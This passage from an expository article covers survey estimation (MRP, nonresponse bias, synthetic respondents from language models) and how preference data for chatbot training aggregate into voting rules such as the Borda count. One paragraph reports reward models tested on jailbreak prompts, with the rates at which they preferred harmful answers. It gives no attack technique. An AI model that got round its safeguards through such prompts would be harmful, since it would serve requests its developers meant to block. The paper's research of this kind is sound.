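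In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) measured this bias by comparing estimates with election results. They used the Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, and kept only respondents who had voted according to official records. That left 26,951 people in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024, a median of 62 and 50 per congressional district. MRP understated the Republican share by an average of 16 to 18 points in both elections.

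Most of this error arose because Republicans were underrepresented in the sample. In 2020, their odds of appearing in it were about 0.6 times those of Democrats. The survey's weights, which this version of MRP didn't use, account for about 62 per cent of that imbalance on the log-odds scale. Partial pooling added to the error by pulling the districts' estimates closer together, so the errors were largest in the most Republican districts.

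Metrick and Wang then corrected the 2024 estimates with two numbers learned from 2020, one that shifts every district's log-odds and one that spreads the districts apart. After the correction, 95 per cent uncertainty bands contained the real result in 98.2 per cent of districts. A correction like this requires a true result to learn from, which elections provide but most policy questions don't.

When researchers have no outside data to check a survey against, they can use evidence from the survey itself. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, used respondents' reluctance to take part to infer what the people who refused were like. The correction was substantial for a few attitudes and negligible for most, so a survey with a sixteen-point error on voting isn't necessarily as wrong about everything else.

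Even a very large sample can give a wrong estimate if it doesn't represent the group. In spring 2021, a Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey with official counts. By May, it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points (Bradley, *Unrepresentative big surveys*, 2021). According to Harvard (2021), after adjustment for bias, the survey that April was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people, while an Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 carefully chosen respondents came close to the official figures.

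A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, explains how so many answers can be worth so little. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, give it as

$$\hat p-p=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they take part. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without it, the sample is only about as accurate as a random sample of f/((1 − f)ρ²) people. If 3 million out of 300 million people respond and ρ is 0.005, their answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

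Kawano and colleagues tested several remedies by estimating public health coverage in 281 areas, using the records of about 1.5 million Californians as a complete population. About 74,000 people selected themselves into a sample, with a probability that depended partly on income, which the models had no data on. Under the strongest selection, this sample was about as informative as a random sample of 7 people. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) had a typical error of about 17 percentage points, and its 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true value. A similar model fitted to a random sample of some 7,000 people had a typical error of about 6 percentage points.

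When selection was mild, MRP with the large sample had a typical error of about 3.5 points, which was lower than the other model's error with the random sample. But an analyst usually doesn't know how strong the selection was. The safest way to use the large sample was to combine it with the random one, provided that people in both had been asked the question of interest. This reduced the error to about 4 points even under the strongest selection. The online consultations that Lequeu and colleagues collected have no random sample to combine them with.

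### Stated and learned pooling

MRP and meta-learning both use data from other groups to learn about a new one, and they are closely related mathematically. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) showed that MAML, a widely used meta-learning algorithm, amounts to a form of empirical Bayes. Estimating κ from the data and then using it to pull each group towards the average is also an empirical Bayes method.

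A transformer can learn to pool without being programmed to. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to estimate the true rates behind batches of simulated counts. The rates in each batch come from one distribution, which the network isn't given. The best way to estimate them is to infer the distribution from the whole batch and pull each estimate towards it, so training to minimise the error moves the network towards partial pooling. Cannella and colleagues proved that the ideal version of such an estimator adapts to any distribution within a fixed range, with nearly the smallest possible error.

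*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports similar behaviour on regression problems, where a transformer trained on enough examples made almost the same predictions as the ideal Bayesian method. Both results rely on plentiful simulated data, whereas GPO had at most 18 American groups to learn from, so the results don't guarantee that GPO pools well.

The pooling assumptions in MRP are explicit. The formula above implies that, on the logit scale, the difference between men and women is the same at every age. A critic who doubts this can add a term that lets the difference vary with age and see whether the estimates change. A trained network also has assumptions about which groups resemble each other and how much they differ, but these depend on the groups it was trained on and are spread across its parameters, with no single parameter like κ to inspect.

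GPO also can't give less weight to a small sample, as the κ formula does, because sample size isn't one of its inputs. But a network can pick up patterns that the designer of an MRP model left out, and the MRP model's stated assumptions may be false.

### A comparison with 50 to 800 respondents

Researchers can also use language models to simulate missing respondents, but few studies have compared these synthetic respondents with survey statisticians' usual methods. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) makes this comparison using the Korea Media Panel Survey. Kim registered the methods, measures and decision rule in advance.

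Kim divided the 2024 survey's 8,675 respondents by sex and seven age bands into fourteen cells. The task was to estimate the share of each cell that used services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid content. Kim gave the methods data from only 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 respondents, drawn by household, and treated the full survey results as the correct answers. Each test was repeated with 200 different draws. In some tests, one cell had no respondents, and in others the methods used 2024 data to estimate the 2025 results.

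The comparison covered ten methods. Four used the new respondents in conventional ways: direct estimation, reweighting to match known population totals, a regression on age and sex, and the average over all respondents. Two used partial pooling, one through MRP and the other through the beta formula above. Two relied on an earlier year's survey, one of them updating it with the new answers. The last two used synthetic respondents, with either Google's Gemini or LG's EXAONE generating answers for Korean personas.

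One of the synthetic methods used the language model's share for each cell as a prior, putting it in place of the average μ in the partial-pooling formula. The other compared synthetic and real shares in the cells with respondents, estimated how the difference changed with age, and subtracted this estimated bias from every cell's synthetic share. After seeing the results, Kim added a hybrid that uses the synthetic share as another predictor in the MRP regression.

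The table gives the average error in percentage points for six services. The rows for the prior and the correction use EXAONE, and the hybrid uses Gemini.

| Method | All cells sampled: 50 people | 100 | 800 | Target cell empty: 50 people | 100 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimation | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| Beta formula | 10.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
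| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Synthetic shares as prior | 10.3 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Synthetic shares, corrected | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| MRP with synthetic covariate | 7.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Previous year's survey | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

MRP was as accurate with 100 respondents, or about seven per cell, as direct estimation was with about 384. MRP was still 1.7 points ahead at 800 respondents, although Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up between 200 and 400. Because the targets were the cells themselves, there was nothing to reweight, so MRP's advantage came entirely from pooling. Age probably predicts media use better than it predicts most opinions, so the advantage may be smaller in a survey about politics.

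The synthetic prior was useless for an empty cell. With no real answers, y and n are both zero, so the formula returns the synthetic share no matter how many people in other cells have answered. That estimate was worse than assuming that the cell matched the average of the other cells.

Correcting the synthetic shares worked better. With 50 respondents and an empty target cell, this method had a smaller error than MRP in 92.5 per cent of draws, short of the 97.5 per cent the registered rule required. A stronger version of MRP, which accounts for the order of the age bands, reduced the gap from about 1.6 points to 0.3. With 400 or more respondents, even ordinary MRP was clearly more accurate.

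Some of the synthetic panel's errors arose because its youngest character was 19. Its "teenagers" were therefore all 19, while the real ones were 10 to 19. The synthetic teenagers' answers were about 7 points from those of real 19-year-olds and 12 points from those of the whole teenage cell. Reweighting can't correct this, because the panel has no younger teenagers to give more weight to.

The same synthetic data became useful as a covariate in MRP. With Gemini, this hybrid reduced MRP's error for an empty cell by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and by 0.9 with 800. With EXAONE, it reduced the error by at most 0.8 points. The regression uses only the differences between cells in the synthetic data, and estimates how much weight to give them from real respondents. If a language model overstates everyone's use of a service but correctly predicts that young people use it more, the overstatement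 doesn't harm the estimate. However, Kim designed the hybrid after the main comparison, so this result needs confirmation on new data.

The intervals were too narrow for every method that reported them, containing the true share between 52 and 91 per cent of the time. When every cell had respondents, MRP's 95 per cent intervals contained the true share 86 per cent of the time with 50 respondents and 82 per cent with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but didn't remove the errors built into the model.

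With 200 or fewer new respondents, the previous year's survey beat every method that relied only on new respondents or synthetic data. The comparison was unfair because the old survey had 9,699 respondents, and it did worse than MRP when Kim cut it to the size of the new sample. Still, the full survey is a real option for somebody who already has it, which fits Wang and colleagues' results from reusing another wave's answers.

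These results come from a single Korean survey. The missing cells were also fairly easy to fill, because people of the same age and the opposite sex were always in the sample.

### When synthetic respondents match real opinion

The accuracy of synthetic respondents depends partly on how the researcher asks the question. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to predict how 20 groups, defined by race, gender and ideology, would answer 84 policy questions. In one version, the model played a member of the group twenty times and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, it estimated in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each option.

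When the model played individuals, its twenty answers were far too alike, with a standard deviation on average 0.42 lower than that of real answers. Asking it for percentages almost removed the problem, leaving the standard deviation 0.04 too high. It also gave the more accurate distribution in 77 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, but Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with ten open-weight models in *Survey Response Generation*. Of the eight methods they used to generate 32 million answers, asking the model for a probability for each option consistently reproduced subgroups' distributions best.

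An estimate can match the overall opinion of a population but be badly wrong about the groups within it. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and 45 per cent of one and 55 per cent of the other say yes. In a synthetic version of that population, the figures are 10 and 90 per cent. Half of each population says yes overall, but group membership explains 1 per cent of the variation in the real answers and 64 per cent in the synthetic ones.

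*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports exaggeration of this kind in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the American General Social Survey, political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explained 60 to 69 per cent. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 per cent in the survey and up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The exaggeration was at least as strong in the larger models as in the smallest.

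Errors like these would lead to bad decisions. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find the demographic group with the highest support for a view, the models picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases. They also overstated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. Yet most of the models closely reproduced the overall distribution of American answers when asked for percentages.

Chen and colleagues found that the same models predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On the American questions, the best model only equalled the table's accuracy of 59 per cent. On questions from the World Values Survey, every model was at least 11 points less accurate. Giving a model more details about a person may not solve this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a collection of 19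 preregistered studies that built "digital twins" from extensive data on real people. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated.

Flattening and exaggeration can happen together, with answers that vary too little within groups and too much between them. Both errors make group membership look more important than it is. But *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compared countries and found that the differences between them were too small in some simulations and too large in others. It is therefore sensible to check the particular feature an analysis depends on, as *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) recommends. For example, a simulation that gets national totals right may be good enough for a national forecast but misleading about which region to campaign in.

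### From opinion to decision

An accurate survey might show that 46 per cent of a town supports a proposal, but whether the proposal should then fail depends on a decision rule that the survey doesn't supply. The estimate itself depends on whose opinion the survey is meant to measure. Metrick and Wang weighted their cells by the number of expected voters, whereas weighting by the number of residents would have estimated the opinion of all residents.

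Ordinary MRP estimates the answers to each question separately, which is a further limitation when there are several options. *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) partly addresses this by treating each combination of answers as its own category. For example, three party affiliations and a yes-or-no question produce six categories, and the model estimates the share of each area's population in each one.

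The same approach could in principle estimate how many people hold each possible ranking of three options, since there are also six of those. Those counts would provide nearly everything in a preference profile except people's names. The amount of data needed would grow quickly as options are added, since five options have 120 possible rankings. Even a perfect estimate would not settle which voting rule to use. In the example with 100 people, plurality picks A and the Borda count picks B.

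## How many answers are needed from each person?

Finding out how many people hold each ranking usually takes more than one answer per person. The two populations that Kim, Zhang and colleagues constructed have identical win rates for X, Y and Z. If everyone compares X with Y and then Y with Z, a third of the people in one population choose Y both times, while nobody in the other does. The totals for each question are the same in both populations, so the pollster can see the difference only by keeping each person's two answers together.

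With three options, a pollster could ask each person to rank them. A chatbot has countless possible answers, so its developer can ask each person about only a few. The developer then has to assume something about how preferences for different answers are related.

### People as directions

Ge and colleagues assume the linear model described earlier, in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. In symbols, it is the inner product of the option's embedding φ, which lists its d features, and the person's weights θ, whose overall length is 1:

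$$u_\theta(\phi)=\theta\cdot\phi=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\phi_j,\qquad \|\theta\|=1$$

A person is then an arrow of length 1 that points towards what they like. Suppose a chatbot's answers differ only in length and formality, where east means longer and north means more formal. The arrow points east for somebody who wants long answers and doesn't care about formality, and north-east for somebody who wants long, formal answers and cares equally about both qualities.

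A comparison between options a and b depends only on the difference between their embeddings, q = φ_a − φ_b. The person chooses a, or "says yes" to q, if q points less than 90 degrees away from θ. Each question therefore cuts the circle in half, and the answer shows which half contains θ.

### What one comparison can show

An option's average utility is the inner product of its embedding with the average voter θ̄, the mean of everyone's preference vectors. One comparison per person is enough to find θ̄ if the questions point in random directions.

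To see why, imagine asking one person about every possible direction, and recording the question's direction for each yes and zero for each no. The directions they say yes to lie symmetrically around their own arrow, so the average of all the records points the same way as θ. Its length is a known constant c_d, which is 1/π in two dimensions and shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Because averages add up across people, it doesn't matter that each person answers only one of the questions:

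$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q_1(q)\,q\big]$$

Here Q₁(q) is the share of the population that says yes to q. If 70 per cent of users point east and 30 per cent west, the formula gives an average voter of length 0.4 pointing east, so longer answers have higher average utility.

The same data can't show how much people differ. Two people whose preferences point in opposite directions always give opposite answers, so together they add one yes and one no to any question. Replacing an east–west pair with a north–south pair therefore doesn't change the results.

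In a polarised population, half the people point east and half point west, while in an even population, people point in all directions equally. Every question splits both populations 50–50, and every option has an average utility of zero in both. But making an answer one unit longer raises utility by 1 for half the polarised population and lowers it by 1 for the other half, while making it more formal affects nobody. In the even population, either change produces gains and losses with a standard deviation of about 0.71. A developer who wants to avoid large losses for part of the population would therefore treat the two populations differently.

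The populations also differ in how much they gain from having a choice. If users can pick between an answer that is one unit longer and one that is one unit shorter, everyone in the polarised population gets a utility of 1, while the average in the even population is 0.64.

### Two questions, 45 degrees apart

Two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. In question 1, the first answer is much longer and slightly more formal than the second, so q points 22.5 degrees north of east. In question 2, the first answer is much longer and slightly less formal, so q points 22.5 degrees south of east.

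| Answers | Polarised population | Even population |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to question 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Yes to question 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Yes to both | 50% | 37.5% |
| No to both | 50% | 37.5% |
| Yes to one, no to the other | 0% | 25% |

The people who split their answers are those who care mostly about formality, and the polarised population has none of them.

If the two camps had pointed north and south instead, every member would have split their answers. For any pair of questions 45 degrees apart, either all of a polarised population splits or none of it does, depending on where the camps lie. Averaged over pairs facing in all directions, the rate of split answers is a quarter, exactly as in the even population. A developer therefore has to look at the results of particular pairs of questions to tell the two populations apart.

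The general formula for the spread resembles the one for the average voter:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^{\top}\big]=\frac{1}{c_d^{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{q,q'}\big[Q_2(q,q')\,q\,q'^{\top}\big]$$

Q₂(q, q′) is the share of people who say yes to both questions. The left-hand side is a table of the average product of each pair of weights. Together with θ̄, this table gives the variance of any option's utility. The method works because one person's two answers are both rough measurements of the same θ. Multiplying answers from two different people would give only the product of the averages.

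By the same reasoning, k comparisons per person give the average product of any k weights, which is called a kth moment. More surprisingly, Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine all the moments, and therefore the whole distribution of voters. Single comparisons already determine the odd-order moments, which are all zero in both the polarised and the even population. Two comparisons also determine the even-order moments, because a product of an even number of weights splits into two products of an odd number, such as four weights into three and one, and each of a person's two answers supplies one of these.

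One graded comparison per person also determines the distribution. Each person says whether the first option is better than the second by at least a set margin. With a margin of 0.5 and options one unit apart, every such question gets a yes from a third of the even population. In the polarised population, half say yes when the first option is longer, and nobody does when it is only more formal. Nearly any margin works, but everyone has to apply the same one, and people may not agree on what counts as a strong preference.

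A pollster can also learn more from one answer by offering three options. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the correlations, such as whether people who like one option also tend to like another, and argue for asking people to choose the best of three. Asking for the best of three would also settle the case of X, Y and Z.

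### A proof that average utility can't be learned

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) appears to contradict this by proving that anonymous comparisons can't reveal how options rank by average reward, its term for utility.

No fixed number of comparisons is enough for all populations with the same average utilities. If everyone's utilities in a population are multiplied by 100, and these people become 1 per cent of a larger population in which everyone else is indifferent between all the options, then every option's average utility stays the same. But 99 per cent of the answers are now coin tosses. A larger multiplier, with a proportionally smaller share of people who have preferences, brings the data arbitrarily close to pure noise.

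Two populations can even produce identical data and have opposite rankings by average utility. Suppose everyone in the first population chooses A over B 55 per cent of the time. In the second, nine people in ten choose A 61 per cent of the time, and the tenth chooses it 1 per cent of the time. With one anonymous comparison per person, A wins 55 per cent of the comparisons in both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, A's average utility is 0.20 higher than B's in the first population and 0.06 lower in the second.

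Both theorems are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Giving every person's weights a length of 1 rules out the trick with the multiplier, since nobody can care 100 times as much as others or be indifferent to everything. A strong preference is then one that is strong relative to the same person's other preferences.

Limiting the size of utilities isn't enough, though. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known amount of noise, but assume nothing about how a person's utilities for different options are related. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person still fails.

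Ge and colleagues' result also depends on being able to choose the questions freely. Suppose east represents longer answers and north represents more formal ones. 60 per cent of users care mostly about formality and slightly prefer longer answers, so their preferences point 80 degrees north of east. The other 40 per cent care only about getting short answers, so theirs point west. If two answers differ only in length, 60 per cent of users choose the longer one, although an extra unit of length lowers average utility by 0.30. If the longer answer is also slightly less formal, so that the difference between the answers points 15 degrees south of east, nobody chooses it, which shows that the majority's preference for length was weak.

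A developer who could ask only about length would never find this out. Ge and colleagues assume the developer can produce two options that differ in any direction, and leave open the case where the questions are restricted.

Noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of the impossibility for people who never make mistakes, and Ge and colleagues extend their own results for one and two comparisons to noisy answers. This extension requires the noise to have a known form that is the same for everyone. People who answer at random add nothing to the estimate of θ̄ on average, so if those who like short answers are also more careless, the estimate will understate their views.

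| | Utilities | Questions | Answers | Does one anonymous comparison per person rank options by average utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Linear in known features, equal length for everyone | Any direction | Exact, or noise of a known form | Yes |
| Shirali and colleagues | Any size, no link between options | Fixed options | Any continuous noise model | No |
| Aiyer and Shao | Between 0 and 1, no link between options | Fixed options | Bradley–Terry noise of known strength | No |

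Existing RLHF data probably don't meet the conditions for the positive result. Developers have embeddings, but people usually compare pairs of responses that a chatbot happened to produce, and these pairs may not cover every direction in the embedding space.

### Linked and repeated answers

Linking two answers by the same person helps even without the geometric assumptions. If everybody chooses A 55 per cent of the time, 30.3 per cent of people will choose it twice in a row, compared with 33.5 per cent in the population with the hostile minority. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of excess to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people. They prove that M-estimators, a class that covers most practical learning methods, can't do this consistently from anonymous data.

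Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In a simulation with three equally large types of user, options on either side of the middle had the highest average reward. The corrected version favoured those options, while ordinary DPO favoured the middle. The correction is approximate, and it worked better when they made it stronger than their theory recommends.

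An exact method is available if the developer knows each person's type and can put every question to one person of each type. Suppose two types are equally common, and one chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Both choose A in 27 per cent of cases and both choose B in 7 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the natural logarithm of 27/7, about 1.35, is the sum of the two types' utility gaps between A and B, so the average gap is about 0.67.

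This method discards the 66 per cent of cases in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no consistent method of training the chatbot directly can use these cases. In a test with simulated users and the language model Llama-3-8B, training on unanimous answers raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent.

Aiyer and Shao instead ask the same person to compare the same two options several times. If the person chooses a over b with probability p, and β is the known parameter that sets how consistent people are, the utility gap is

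$$u(a)-u(b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term p^k is the chance that the person chooses a k times in a row, so d repeats are enough to estimate the first d terms. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

This series gives a simple estimator. If a person chooses a in w of d comparisons, the estimated gap is (H_w − H_{d−w})/β, where H_w is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w and H₀ is 0. For two choices out of three, this gives (1.5 − 1)/β, or 0.5/β. The average of these estimates over many people is very close to the true average gap, even though each estimate is crude.

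The number of repeats needed grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. The obvious alternative is to fit each person's utility gap within the permitted limits and average the results, but this can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². It is biased because when a person's true gap is at the upper limit, the estimate can be too low but never too high. If Δ halves, this method may need four times as many repeats, while methods with logarithmic growth need only a fixed number more.

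Another version picks a random number of repeats for each person. In simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person, although a few people had to answer many more.

Data like these are scarce. LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset, or fewer than three per user on average. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, but if people remember their previous answer and give it again, the repeats add no information.

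### How many people?

Each person may need to give only one or two answers, but the number of people can still be large. In Ge and colleagues' model, the number of people needed to estimate θ̄ to within ε grows in proportion to d/ε². With d = 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 people before multiplying by a constant. Estimating the spread from two comparisons per person also takes a number of people roughly proportional to d.

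Guarantees for estimating finer detail require far more people. For the fourth moments, the number of people grows with the number of features, d, as d² if each person answers four questions and as about d¹⁴ if each answers two. With ten features, the two-question guarantee requires more than 100 trillion people. A better analysis might reduce this figure, but the theorem that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution clearly doesn't make such a survey practical. Choosing a set of options so that everybody likes at least one of them also requires detailed information. With ten features, utilities of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, Ge and colleagues' formula requires 200 orders of moments.

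Finding the winner under a particular voting rule can be much easier, because the pollster can apply the rule to a random sample of rankings. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, worked out how large the sample must be to find the right winner with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume a margin of victory of at least a share ε of the voters, meaning that at least that share would have to change their ballots to produce a different winner. With m options, these samples are sufficient, up to a constant:

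| Voting rule | Sample size |
|---|---|
| Plurality | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Borda count | log(m/δ)/ε² |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | log³(m/δ)/ε² |
| Single transferable vote | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² |

None of these formulas depends on the size of the electorate. For plurality, the number of options doesn't matter either, since only a few options can have a large share of first choices. Under the Borda count, many options can have high scores, so the sample has to estimate all of them accurately at once. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, has a much higher bound, but nobody has shown that it needs that many people.

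Dey's thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), gives the constant for the Borda count, for which a sample of (9/2ε²) ln(2m/δ) people is enough. For ten options, a 10 per cent margin and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 2,700 people. Increasing the number of options to 100 raises it only to about 3,700, but keeping ten options and halving the margin to 5 per cent raises it to about 10,800. Each person has to rank all the options, and a ranking of ten options contains the answers to 45 pairwise comparisons. One could also estimate Borda scores from single comparisons, but that would take more people.

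The pollster usually doesn't know the margin in advance. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a result by Lirong Xia that if people vote independently with the same probabilities, the margin is nearly always proportional either to the number of voters n or to √n. In the second case ε is about 1/√n, so 1/ε² is about n and sampling hardly reduces the number of people to ask. For elections decided district by district, *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (2022) gives a method that doesn't require the margin to be known, but it only works for two candidates.

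### How many issues?

A legislature or a chatbot has to take positions on many issues, and a sample will cover only some of them. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models the data as pairs of a person and an issue, both drawn at random. The aim is to choose a position on each issue so that, on average, the positions agree with as many people as possible. For yes-or-no issues, one answer per person is enough to do this.

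The danger is overfitting, which means choosing positions that suit the sample but not the population. How serious it is depends on which combinations of positions are possible. Qiu measures this with the VC dimension V, the largest number of issues on which every combination of yes and no is available. If a party picks a point on a left–right scale, and that point determines its position on every issue, V is 1. If it can decide each of 1,000 issues separately, V is 1,000. If its positions follow from 20 weights, as in the linear model, V is at most 20.

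Qiu's bound is the number of person–issue pairs that makes the sample a reliable guide to every available set of positions at once:

$$|S|\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here c is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set's rate of agreement in the sample is then within ε of its rate in the population. The set that agrees with the most sampled answers therefore has a population rate within 2ε of the best possible. Ignoring logarithms, the party that decides 1,000 issues separately needs 50 times as many answers as the one whose positions follow from 20 weights.

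For issues with N possible outcomes, Qiu gives a bound on the number of answers needed that grows with the number of issues times N log N. The bound ignores correlations between issues, which could reduce that number. Qiu also proves impossibility theorems in the style of Arrow's.

Qiu suggests applying the framework to language models, but a large neural network can produce so many combinations of answers that its VC dimension is very large, and the bound then guarantees very little. Even when the bound is useful, it covers only average agreement across issues. If an issue accounts for one in a thousand of the sampled questions, taking the wrong side on it lowers average agreement by at most 0.001, even if the whole population is on the other side.

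## Which voting rule does a learned preference function follow?

Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to comparisons from people who disagree combines their conflicting preferences into a single score for each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, these scores come to rank the options by Borda count, so collecting more data doesn't make the model follow a different rule.

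### The Borda theorem

The theorem assumes that every pair of options comes up equally often and that the model is free to give each option any score. Let p(a, c) be the pairwise win rate of a against c, and let σ be the logistic function, so that the model predicts a win rate of σ(u(a) − u(c)). Fitting adjusts the scores until no small change would make the data more probable. At that point, every option a satisfies

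$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(u(a)-u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The right-hand side is a's Borda count, measured in shares of the population instead of votes, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that count. The fitted model therefore gets each option's Borda count right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

To finish the proof, we add ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself. The left-hand side is now S(u(a)), where S(x) is the sum of σ(x − u(c)) over all the options. S is the same function for every option and rises with x, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Developers often add a penalty for large scores, but the result still holds because this adds a multiple of x to S, which still rises.

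Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 rank A > B > C and 40 rank B > C > A. A is the favourite of a majority and beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda count, with 140 points from 40 wins over A and 100 over C, while A has 120 and C has 40. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these people's comparisons gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's.

| Comparison | Real win rate | Fitted model's prediction |
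|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model is off by about 18 points on every pair, but A's two win rates add up to 120 in both columns. B comes first because everyone prefers it to C, while 40 people prefer C to A.

The "voters" can also be criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some labels favoured the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer in 3.7 per cent of cases, and one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4 per cent. A model trained on both preferred it in 25.1 per cent, though nobody had decided how much helpfulness should count against harm. Estimating a distribution of scores for each answer and judging the answer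 by the low end reduced that rate to 13.4 per cent.

### Comparisons and ratings give different winners

If people rated each option with a number, a developer would probably use least-squares regression. This gives each option the score s that minimises the average of (s − rating)². The derivative is zero when s equals the average rating, so regression ranks options by average utility if the ratings are on a common scale. In the college admissions example, regression would keep the information on Pell Grants that a Bradley–Terry model drops.

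Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula showing that the Borda count in effect averages an option's percentile in each person's own ranking, rather than how much each person values the option. A student who would lose ten points of benefit therefore has no more influence than one who would gain a single point. This is bad for the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which is sometimes desirable.

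The two methods agree if each person's utility for an option differs from that option's average by a random amount, and these amounts are independent and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for all options. The methods can give different results when some options are more divisive than others.

An option can have the highest average utility and win every majority vote, yet not have the highest Borda count. In an example from the same paper, 60 per cent of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90 per cent value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values c at 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a beats each rival with 60 per cent of the vote. But b beats c with 90 per cent, which gives b the highest Borda count.

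Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour an option that nobody likes much. Three equally large groups of users differ over the length of summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility. But if everyone answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of comparisons with short ones and the same share with long ones, so they have the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny, but a chatbot trained only to maximise its score would produce medium summaries every time. DPO has the same problem because it also ranks answers by Borda count.

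Medium summaries would lose if people answered less consistently. Halving every utility gap in the Bradley–Terry formula makes answers noisier and reduces the medium summaries' win rate to about 48 per cent. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so win rates reflect how strongly people feel. It flattens for large gaps, where a gap of 8 has hardly more effect than a gap of 4. The winner can therefore depend on how consistently people answer, even if their preferences stay the same.

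### The alternatives that people happen to see

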